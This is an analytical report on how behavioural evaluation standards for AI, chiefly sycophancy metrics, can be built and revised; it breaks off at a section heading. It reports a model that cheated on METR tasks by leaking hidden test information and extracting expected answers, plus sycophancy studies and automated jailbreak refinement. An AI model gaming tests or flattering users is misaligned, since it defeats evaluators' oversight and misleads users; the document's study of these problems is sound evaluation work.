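# Keeping AI behaviour standards current: how shared metrics can be revised as models change

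## What is a behavioural transparency standard, and which parts of it can be revised?

A behavioural transparency standard is a shared specification of which behaviours AI developers should measure in their models, how to measure them, and what to publish about the results. Behaviour here means what a model tends to do, such as flattering its users, misreporting its own work or refusing harmless requests, as distinct from capability, which is what it can do. As of October 2026, no standard covering model behaviour as a whole appears to be in force, though companies, researchers and standards bodies have built pieces of one.

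The problem appears when a reader compares two developers' results on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o, an older model behind ChatGPT, and scores of 0.052 and 0.040 for the main and reasoning versions of GPT-5, where lower is better. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. A customer could easily conclude that both companies' new models have low sycophancy. But OpenAI does not explain beside its scores what the scale is or what its graders counted, and Anthropic's summary describes the result in words, so the customer can't tell from these statements whether the two companies measured the same thing.

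### From a behaviour to a published number

A score like 0.052 results from a series of choices, and a standard must either fix each choice or leave it to the developer. The sycophancy examples in the table are illustrations, not any company's actual test.

| Layer | What it is | In a sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The behaviour one wants to know about, as distinct from any one measure of it | Telling users what they want to hear |
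| Test items | The prompts or simulated situations that testers put to the model | A user shares a weak business plan and asks for an opinion |
| Harness | The software, tools and settings through which testers run the model | Standing instructions to the model, memory on or off, length of the conversation |
| Rubric | The written criteria for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour | Praise that the plan does not merit counts; a polite opening does not |
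| Judge | The person or AI model that applies the rubric | A second language model, with human graders checking a sample |
| Metric | The rule that turns observed behaviour into a number or grade | The share of responses that the judge marks as sycophantic |
| Reporting format | The form of the published result and the details that go with it | A percentage with sample size, model version and settings |
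| Pass mark | The score at which a result counts as acceptable | Below 5% |

The standard's metric vocabulary is the set of agreed names and definitions for behaviours and their measures. Two developers can both use the word "sycophancy" but differ in every row below it, and a change in any of those rows can change the published result even if the model stays the same.

A narrow construct of sycophancy might cover only a model that abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A wide one would add unearned praise and agreement with a user's delusions. Rival measures of sycophancy differ in what they include. Anthropic separately reports a related behaviour, "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It found slightly more of them in Sonnet 5 even though sycophancy fell. If Anthropic had defined its construct as failing to give users a fair assessment,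 the two changes would have partly cancelled out.

OpenAI's two measurements of sycophancy in GPT-5 show how the choice of test items affects a result. In the offline test, OpenAI ran the models on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a bad response. The main GPT-5 model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In the online test, OpenAI took a random sample of responses from early trials with real users, and found that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying ones. All three figures show an improvement, but a standard that did not specify the source of the items would let a developer choose which figure to report. The choice of items also affects the level of a score. The main safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consist of conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI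 cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The harness matters because a model's answer depends on what surrounds the question. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI reported that stored memories of a user had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A test with memory switched off would miss those cases. The harness also affects scores on capability tests. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for Meta's language model LLaMA 65B on the same multiple-choice exam, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed only because the harnesses did.

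Evaluators can reach different results from the same transcript if they use different rubrics or judges. For example, a response might open with "What a thoughtful plan!" and then give sound criticism. A rubric under which such courtesies count as sycophancy will flag many more responses than one under which they don't. Judges can also differ. On factual errors, rather than sycophancy, OpenAI's AI judge and human graders agreed 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the AI judge tended to catch real errors that the humans had missed. Replacing the humans with that judge would therefore tend to raise the measured error rate of an unchanged model.

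The choice of metric can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades 100 responses from each of two models for flattery, from 0 (none) to 1 (gross). Model A flatters mildly, at 0.3, in 20 responses and grossly in 2. Model B flatters grossly in 5 and not at all in the rest. B looks better on the average grade, which is 0.08 for A and 0.05 for B, and on the share of responses with any flattery, which is 22% for A and 5% for B. But A looks better on the share with gross flattery, which is 2% for A and 5% for B. The metric can also change the size of a measured improvement. OpenAI found that the share of factual claims with an error was 26% smaller for the main GPT-5 model than for GPT-4o, while the share of responses with at least one major error was 44% smaller.

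How much of this a reader can see depends on the reporting format. The pass mark then determines whether a score is acceptable. OpenAI set no pass mark for its sycophancy scores. At a pass mark of 0.05, the reasoning version of GPT-5 would have passed and the main version would have failed, but both would have passed at 0.06.

### How testers build a behaviour evaluation

Behaviour is harder to define than capability. A capability test usually has an answer key. A sum is right or wrong, and a program passes its tests or fails them. Nobody can write such a key for a long conversation with a distressed user, where many replies are defensible and the harmful ones may differ from the good ones only in emphasis. Testers have to choose something observable to stand in for a broader tendency or risk, and people can dispute both the choice and how it is applied in each case.

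Testers start by setting up situations in which the behaviour could plausibly occur. For a chatbot, a second AI model may play the user over many turns. For a coding agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, testers may set up a real codebase. They can then repeat the same situation with different models, which they cannot do with live traffic. Some testers make the situation realistic so that the result predicts what the model will do in use. Others vary the conditions widely to find out which ones trigger the behaviour. With the weak business plan, for example, a tester might keep the plan constant and vary only whether the user claims to have quit a job to pursue it.

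Testers write the rubric next, preferably after reading actual transcripts, since real responses contain edge cases that nobody thinks of in advance. An AI judge then uses the rubric to mark whether the behaviour occurred in each transcript, which gives a frequency. That frequency is only as accurate as the judge's marks, so testers need to check them against careful human judgement. They also need to keep looking for behaviour that the rubric does not mention, because a new model may respond to an old situation in a way that no earlier model did. It helps to update one component at a time, so that testers can trace a shift in the score to a single change.

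An evaluation can have all of these parts and still miss the behaviour. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, its offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good". Rare behaviours are even harder to detect. OpenAI says emotional dependency on a chatbot is difficult to measure partly because it appears to be uncommon. The company was asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers to comment on its definitions as well as its methods.

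### What a revision does to earlier results

Every layer can be revised, but some revisions make it harder to compare new results with earlier ones. Changing the pass mark causes almost no difficulty, since anyone can compare the old scores with the new mark. If the metric changes, old scores can be recalculated with simple arithmetic, provided that developers kept the judge's verdict on each response and not just the total. If the rubric or judge changes, testers can regrade stored responses without running the old models again.

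When test items are added or the harness changes, testers have to rerun the old model in its old form, which they may not have. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that its comparison scores for live models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores at launch.

Regrading old responses may not be enough when a revision changes the construct, meaning the behaviour being measured. For example, if version 2 of a standard counts agreement with delusions as sycophancy and version 1 did not, the old test items may never have given a model the chance to agree with a delusion. The two versions' sycophancy scores would then measure different things.

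Linking means estimating how scores on one version of a metric correspond to scores on another. Testers can do this by running the same fixed model, called an anchor model, under both versions. Deprecation is a formal notice that people should no longer use a metric, or part of one, for current models. A living taxonomy is a set of categories that its maintainers revise by a stated procedure, keeping a record of every version. The review body is the group with authority to approve changes to the standard.

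A metric can also become less useful even if nobody changes it. Saturation occurs when scores are so close to a test's limit that the test no longer distinguishes between models. In its Astra card, OpenAI deprecated two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) for this reason. Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour.

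### The pieces that already exist

The fullest behavioural reporting today is in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to report its safety and capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, covers harmful requests, child safety, political even-handedness, honesty and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Anthropic ran most of these evaluations in-house. Each company decides every layer for itself and revises on its own schedule. Within three weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected results from a misconfigured health benchmark, rewrote its account of how often the model reasons about its own grading, and added results from updated alignment evaluations. A public change log records these changes, which is good practice. OpenAI also warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should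 generally not compare scores from earlier cards with its newest ones. If one company's scores are not comparable between cards, scores from different companies are unlikely to be comparable either.

Model specs, in which developers describe how they intend their models to behave, deal with the construct. The main examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, published by the research institute GovAI, Chan argues that developers should also report how well their models follow these documents. Under this proposal, a system card would give an evaluation for each behaviour in the spec or explain why there is none. Developers would add results from after release, compile significant violations, and describe the processes that keep models in line with the spec. Chan illustrates the present gap with the system card for GPT-5.3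 Codex, a coding model. The card covers data-destroying actions but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses to ask for approval when the spec calls for it.

Chan acknowledges that a difference between 95% and 98% adherence may mean little, and that pressure to show good results could push developers to write vaguer specs or leave out the hard behaviours. Chan also notes that different developers' evaluations may not be comparable, even for behaviours with the same name. Adherence reports would therefore connect constructs to tests within each company, but would only partly help customers compare companies.

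ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792:2025) leaves that gap open, because none of its headings names a behaviour such as sycophancy or deception. It sorts the information to disclose into four levels: the context of an AI system (such as labour practices and environmental effects), the system, the model and the dataset. The system-level headings include intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, precluded uses and runtime measurements. A developer could report a sycophancy result under one of the headings and still define sycophancy as it pleased. ISO/IEC intends the document partly as a basis for more specific transparency standards, and a behavioural one could use its terminology.

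STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is much more detailed but covers a much smaller field. Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories and applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, which are capability tests. Developers should state details including the number of items, the scoring method, the exact model version, how well an AI grader matched human graders, and what result would have disproved their conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they assessed, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question or full details of how the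 testers drew out the model's best performance. All three reports predate STREAM, so these results describe reporting practice before the standard existed.

One of their cases shows why a reader needs such details. On a test of virology troubleshooting, OpenAI had o3 and its predecessor o1 choose a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. When the test's makers required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a difference that the first format had not shown. STREAM's criteria would require developers to disclose the answer format they used, but not to use the same one as each other.

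Every Eval Ever, the format that Batzner and colleagues describe, standardises the record of a single test run so that people can collect results from leaderboards, papers and test software in one place. A record has blocks for who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores and their meaning, and optionally the individual responses. The scores block states whether lower or higher is better, which readers need to know to interpret a sycophancy score. The format accepts partial records because a strict one would exclude most existing results, which have large gaps. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time. The format keeps conflicting results side by side, as with the two LLaMA scores. It does not cover which behaviours anyone should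 test or whether a rubric is good.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer for readers on top of these records. Its fields come from a review of 52 papers and from interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. It combines run records with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and traces each score through five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, a subset of it, and the metric. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" through a composite index to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark named MATH-500. The cards also show who reported each score and flag missing settings, thin documentation and disagreement between reports, but they do not assign grades or set pass marks.

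Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 by another count in the same paper). Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, although ordinary tests require only two: the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, and the maximum length of a response. Documentation of the typical benchmark was 10.7% complete. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported the result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't allow for sampling error.

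Part of the gap in these figures may come from how the data were collected, because the collection leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and counts a setting as missing if it did not reach the collected record. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting itself. Their comparison of 180 pairs with reports from both developers and outsiders is some evidence for this, since outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers had filled in none. Safety benchmarks did better than most on independence, with 0.8% of results coming from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents.

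The cards also have a field where developers can state whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded by a newer version. Reuel and colleagues found this field empty for all 635 benchmarks.

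## Why will the first version be imperfect?

Maintainers of a behavioural standard may need that empty status field soon after publication, because a first version can contain serious faults before any model changes. Its definition of a behaviour may be only one of several reasonable ones. It may leave out important behaviours, contain test items that don't work, or depend on judges who disagree about what they have read. Existing benchmarks have all of these faults, although the clearest figure on faulty items comes from a capability test.

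### One name for several behaviours

Researchers have built quite different tests of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three well-known tests on the same models, so their results show whether the scores correlate.

SycEval, by Fanous and colleagues, tests models on mathematical and medical questions that have right answers. Testers push back on a model's answer with increasingly strong rebuttals, from a plain contradiction to one that cites a source. They count a response as "regressive" sycophancy if the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, and they separately record changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

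The opinion tests by Perez and colleagues have no right answers. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of philosophy, politics or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views, so 50% is neutral.

ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, covers personal advice. An AI judge checks whether a response validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts a premise instead of challenging it. In some items, taken from an online forum, a person asks whether they behaved badly, and the other members had decided that they did. A model can score high on ELEPHANT without stating anything false.

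Yang and colleagues tested three small open models at each stage of training. The table compares the base model, which has learned only to continue text, with the finished assistant. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (gives up a correct answer) | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
| Perez (mirrors the user's opinion) | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
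| ELEPHANT (validates socially) | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

The SycEval score fell in all three models and the other two scores rose. Depending on the test, SmolLM3's developer could truthfully report either that training had cut sycophancy by about a third or that it had raised sycophancy by about four-fifths. Averaging the three tests would not help much. A reader who saw only SmolLM3's average, which rises from 59.5 to 69.6, would not know that the model had become better at defending correct answers.

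Among the finished models, OLMo 3 has the highest or joint-highest score on every test, so the tests may rank finished models similarly even though their results conflict on the effect of training. Three small models aren't enough to settle this, especially since their Perez scores are within two points of each other. The base models also produced a lot of malformed text, which Yang and colleagues had to filter out, and this may account for part of the change in scores after training.

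A model can score well on one test and badly on another because the tests measure different habits. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A model might comfort the user and avoid saying the plan should be dropped, yet refuse to accept a wrong sum in the costings. It would do badly on ELEPHANT and well on SycEval. A blunt model that backs down whenever someone disputes its arithmetic would get the opposite results.

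Even a narrower name can cover measures that move in opposite directions. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) compared a base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B with the version trained to follow instructions. On the forum items, ELEPHANT's validation score rose from 0.04 to 0.50, while its score for accepting the user's framing fell from 0.35 to 0.24. The paper also used a different test of whether a model gives up correct answers, in which the user simply doubts the answer. That score rose from 0.58 to 0.75 with instruction training, whereas the SycEval scores in the table fell. The models, questions and pushback all differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But a standard that defined its metric only as "reversing a correct answer under pressure" would allow either test.

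In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue that existing measures reduce sycophancy to agreement, reversal or factual error. They would call a response sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the response less accurate, less critical or less complete. This rule would exclude sympathy for someone whose business has failed, which an ELEPHANT judge could count as validation, but include praise that omits a plan's main flaw, even if every sentence in it is true. The rule seems closer to what people dislike about flattery, but the judge must still decide whether the response got worse, which is the hardest part. Li and colleagues have tried it on only 48 items.

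Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, take the opposite approach and measure one narrow behaviour precisely. Their score shows how far a model's expressed support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent belief in it. They used 349 claims and had AI models write 32 prompts about each one, some credulous and some sceptical. AI judges then estimated the probability that each prompt conveyed for the claim (v) and the probability that the model's response conveyed (c). For each claim, Botas and colleagues fitted the line

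logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), α is the model's starting position on the claim, and β is the slope. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. With a score of 20, a model's answer moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief on this scale. If it conveyed a probability of 50% to an undecided user, it would convey about 61% to a user who seemed 90% sure.

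This method detects partial accommodation, which a test that counted only outright reversals would miss. In conversation, current flagship models scored from about zero (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai). Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, and Claude Fable 5 reached 19. Botas and colleagues included only tasks in which the model should have questioned the claim, so the increase does not simply reflect obedience.

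The Pander Score also depends on design choices. Two AI models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the score seems better suited to comparing models than to checking them against a fixed pass mark. Botas and colleagues also deliberately excluded praise and emotional validation, so their score could not replace ELEPHANT.

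In a first version, it would be better to publish separate metrics, such as "reversal of correct answers", "opinion mirroring" and "unwarranted validation", than to choose one and call it sycophancy. Each metric would still need a specified kind of pushback and source of prompts.

### Behaviours that the first version leaves out

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, shows how much a shared test can omit at first. It tests whether chatbots give hazardous responses to prompts that invite them. Version 0.5, released in 2024, defined 13 hazard categories but had test items for only seven. Version 1.0, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILUMINATE*, tests all 12 of its categories.

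| Hazards | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate | Definitions and tests | Definitions and tests |
| Privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content, specialised advice | Definitions only | Definitions and tests |
| Elections | Separate category, definition only | Part of specialised advice, with tests |

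The number of categories fell from 13 to 12 because MLCommons merged elections into specialised advice, which also covers financial, health and legal matters. All 13 subjects remained, and the number of categories with tests rose from seven to 12. Someone who compared only the total number of categories might wrongly think that coverage had shrunk.

Version 1.0 still has large gaps. It does not test for social bias, which a separate working group was studying. Its prompts represent naive users and users with basic knowledge of how to get around safety rules, but not experts who adapt their attacks to a particular model. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used an automated tool to refine its attacks, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an expert attacker would get a much higher rate of unsafe responses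 than the benchmark measures.

A category's name can hide gaps in what it covers. Under the guidelines for specialised advice, annotators check whether a response gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is right. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, add that the user should consult a doctor, and pass. A reader who saw a good grade for health advice would probably assume that the advice had been checked for accuracy.

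Other gaps arise because AILuminate 1.0 is a single-turn test, in which testers send one prompt and judge one reply. It can't detect hazards that develop over a long conversation, depend on something the user said earlier, or build up through repeated use. For example, Sun and colleagues studied sycophancy by running debates in which a user kept pressing a model on a question without a settled answer. The instruction-trained Gemma model first changed its position after 3.2 turns on average, and a comparable Llama model after 2.8. A single-turn test would have recorded few or none of these reversals.

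A behavioural standard would also need kinds of categories that AILuminate doesn't have. All 12 of its hazards concern the content of a reply, and none covers a model that flatters its user or a coding agent that claims to have done work it hasn't.

### Test items that do not work

Even tests drafted by experts can contain many faulty items. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them. FrontierMath is a capability test with definite answers, so its mistakes are usually easier to catch than those in a behaviour test.

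Faulty problems can hide the progress of the strongest models in particular, because a model that reasons correctly may receive no credit. A model that would have failed the problem anyway loses no points, so an error rate of 42% does not mean that every score was wrong by 42 points.

The items in behaviour tests fail in less obvious ways, such as by changing two things at once. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, criticises it for varying both the timing and the strength of the user's pushback. If a model gives in more often in one condition than in another, testers can't tell whether timing or strength was responsible.

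An item is also faulty if the user gives a good reason to change one's mind, because the test would count a model's sensible change of mind as sycophantic. Botas and colleagues had two AI judges screen their prompts for new evidence. One judge flagged 0.6% of prompts and the other 1.5%, so the fault was rare, but they often flagged different prompts. ELEPHANT's forum items also rely on the community having been right to blame the person who posted. If the community was wrong, a model that sides with that person gets a worse score for giving sound advice.

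Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each checked between 30 and 50 prompts for realism, so they covered at most 750 prompts across four languages. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts in English alone. Ghosh and colleagues also analysed the whole collection for variety and coverage, but that kind of analysis can miss an ambiguous prompt. Nobody can infer from FrontierMath how many behaviour items are faulty, but the maintainers of a first version should expect to withdraw some.

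### Judges who disagree

Good items still need reliable judges. MLCommons states that disagreement between evaluators about individual items accounts for 44–61% of the variance (the spread of marks) in safety measurement, depending on the type of judge. This doesn't mean that about half of the marks are wrong.

The claim rests on *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Messing, who works at New York University and MLCommons, had three AI models judge whether the responses to 141 AILuminate items were safe. He varied the judges' temperature and the wording of their instructions, and repeated every combination eight times, which produced 50,760 judgements. Disagreement over specific items made up 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%.

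The judges in this study disagreed more about which responses were unsafe than about how many. Suppose two judges each read the same 100 responses and flag six as unsafe, but only two of the six are the same. Both report an unsafe rate of 6%, yet they disagree about eight responses. A developer using their marks to decide what to fix would get a different list from each judge. In Messing's data, 94% of the judgements were "safe", and the disagreement came from a small number of borderline cases.

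MLCommons gives a narrower range than the original paper. The upper figure, 60.6%, comes from a smaller side analysis that used three leading models as judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). In the same analysis, the figure was 28.3% for three open-weight judges and 23.8% for the three judges used in the main study, so 24–61% would be a fairer range. Those last three judges produced 43.9% in the main study, so the exact share depends heavily on the sample. It also depends on the statistical model. The main figure rose from 44% to 87% under a model better suited to rare outcomes. Messing treats the order of the sources of variance as more dependable than their sizes.

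*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that Messing's design measures how reliably judges mark individual items, while people who use a benchmark mostly want to know which model is better. Disagreement damages that comparison when judges favour different models. If one judge is lenient towards a particular developer's style, adding thousands of items won't correct the bias, and only adding judges will help. Customers therefore can't use Messing's percentages to decide how far to trust a ranking, though the percentages do show that one judge's list of failures is weak evidence about individual responses.

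Other results suggest the problem is worst for the behaviours a standard would most need to measure. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), AI judges are fairly consistent with themselves but disagree with one another, especially on criteria that need interpretation, such as cultural sensitivity. The paper also warns that simple agreement rates can mislead when one answer is far more common than the other. For example, two judges who each randomly marked 94% of responses as safe would agree about 89% of the time.

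Using several judges reduces the noise. Messing estimates that three judges with three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in a score, by 49% at nine times the cost. But if all the judges share a bias, averaging their marks won't remove it. Human judges also disagree. In another of Messing's tests, nine people rated which country a response favoured. Their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although their combined verdict was much more reliable. If a standard sends difficult cases to a single human reviewer, the new mark may be as uncertain as the one it replaces.

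Test designers must also decide how to handle cases on which judges disagree. Botas and colleagues exclude a response if their two judges' estimates differ by more than 0.2, which removes about 12% of responses. This makes the Pander Score more stable, but it also removes ambiguous replies, and sycophancy is often ambiguous. MLCommons argues that such cases test the most important boundaries and plans to send them to qualified human reviewers. That seems better for a standard, if several people review each case and developers publish the number of disputed cases.

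### Publishing early or waiting

Given all these faults, a standards body might wait until researchers agree on definitions and methods. Li and colleagues offer some support for waiting, although they write about evaluation rather than standards. They argue that better detection can't resolve cases on the border between kindness and sycophancy until someone specifies where the border lies. A body that publishes a standard before settling its definitions may later have to change the construct, which is the most disruptive kind of revision.

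An early score can also mislead people. AILuminate's grades are meant to help non-experts decide whether to buy or release a system, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade. Developers can easily exploit unreliable scores. In a simulation based on ratings of political ideology, Messing found that a developer who submitted ten versions of a model and reported the best result would gain 0.26 points on a five-point scale from noise alone.

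Supporters of early publication reply that use reveals faults that drafting does not. MLCommons, for example, built version 1.0 of AILuminate on feedback from version 0.5. After analysing version 1.0's evaluator and talking to the annotators, it found that the annotation guidelines needed to be clearer and that each response needed more human reviewers. Messing measured the disagreement between judges by running AILuminate's own items. The audit of SycEval and the correction of FrontierMath also came after publication.

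These examples are good evidence that people find faults by running tests, but weaker evidence for publishing early, because a standards body can run many of the same tests in private. Messing found that a $16 pilot with 30 items correctly identified the main source of variance in a $75 study, although the pilot reused data from the full study. A public comment period, which AILuminate 1.0 did not have, might also have exposed some of its omissions before release. None of the sources compares a standard published early with a similar one held back, so they don't show how many additional faults publication reveals.

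Publication brings in critics whom the authors would not have chosen, and it avoids waiting for an agreement that may never come. Research on sycophancy is still producing new definitions. In 2026 alone, Li and colleagues proposed their three conditions, Botas and colleagues introduced the Pander Score, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* added a questionnaire developed with human raters. The case for waiting would be stronger if these definitions were converging, but so far they do not appear to be. Meanwhile, developers continue to publish sycophancy results that customers can't compare.

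The arguments for waiting apply mainly to grades and pass marks, which people act on without examining the method. Critics need definitions, sample items and detailed results to find mistakes, so the arguments for publishing apply mainly to those. MLCommons separated the two kinds of material in 2024, when it released version 0.5 with a warning that nobody should use it to assess the safety of AI systems. A behavioural standard could do the same and add pass marks later, once testers know how much their own choices affect a score. With a Pander Score limit of 20, for example, a model could pass or fail depending on which AI model wrote the prompts.

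## How do changing models spoil a metric that once worked?

A metric can fail later even if its maintainers fix every fault in the first version, because it relies on assumptions about the models it measures. It assumes that some models will fail the test, that none of them has seen the questions, that they do each task roughly as the testers intended, and that they act in the test as they would elsewhere. New models can break any of these assumptions even if the test stays the same.

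### One model, three scores

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, gives models software tasks and rates each task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. From the results it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three very different time horizons, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

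| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR already had a rule for such runs. The choice of rule makes little difference when cheating is rare, but it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result more than twentyfold.

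All three ways of handling cheating have drawbacks. If METR counts it as failure, it assumes the model couldn't have done the work, which may be false. If METR counts it as success, a model gets the same credit for finding a hidden answer as for completing a long piece of software. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Adding more tasks would not settle how METR should score cheating. Suppose a model attempted ten tasks of the same length, solved three honestly, failed three and cheated on four. Its success rate would be 30% if METR counted cheating as failure, 50% if it discarded those runs and 70% if it counted cheating as success. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, these tasks would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second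 and within it under the third. With a thousand tasks in the same proportions, the three percentages would be the same, but their margins of error would be smaller.

More long tasks would still be useful, because the confidence intervals in the table are very wide. But adding tasks wouldn't show which scoring rule is right, since that depends on what the reader wants to know. A company deciding whether to delegate work to the model would want cheating to count as failure. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means might count at least some of the exploits as successes. Closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again would help more than adding new ones, because METR would learn whether the model could do the work honestly.

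METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models rests instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Behaviour metrics can have the same problem. Suppose a rubric for sycophancy checks whether a chatbot gives up a correct figure when the user objects. A newer model with access to the user's files might defend the correct figure in conversation but then enter the user's wrong one in the spreadsheet. A judge who read only the conversation would record a pass. Testers who notice such cases can follow METR's example and report how often they occur, along with the score under each reasonable way of counting them.

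### Scores at the end of the scale

METR's measurement was also difficult because its test was nearly saturated. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The two higher estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore lie in a range where METR has hardly any tasks.

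A capability test saturates when models solve nearly everything, and a behaviour test saturates when they almost never misbehave. But a perfect score on a behaviour test doesn't always mean the behaviour has gone. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested Google's Gemini models with 350 prompts that invite flattery or agreement. In one of the seven prompt categories, the user describes something unethical they have already done and asks the model to approve. Without any special instructions, the models "challenged" the user every time. Yet the same responses averaged 1.81 on a five-point sycophancy scale, where 1 means no sycophancy.

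The two results differ because the pass/fail verdict records only whether the model refused, and a model can refuse while still flattering the user. When a user wanted support for claiming 90% of a house as a home office, one model replied, "I can absolutely validate the spirit of your protest," before declining to endorse the claim. The response passed, but a human rater gave it the worst possible score for sycophancy. Across all 8,830 responses in the study, the verdict explained only 29% of the variation in the AI judge's own sycophancy scores. In a case like this, maintainers could restore some of the test's usefulness by changing the metric and keeping the items.

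If the items have become too easy, maintainers will need harder ones, but keeping only the items that current models fail can bias comparisons with new models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of this method in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions that five chosen models had all failed. Suppose two equally good models each succeed on a random half of a pool of items. If the maintainers keep only the items that the first model failed, that model will score 0% and the second about 50%. A new model can therefore look like an improvement simply because nobody used it to select the items. The same caution applies to the OpenAI safety benchmarks built from earlier models' failures.

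### Test material and test scores in training

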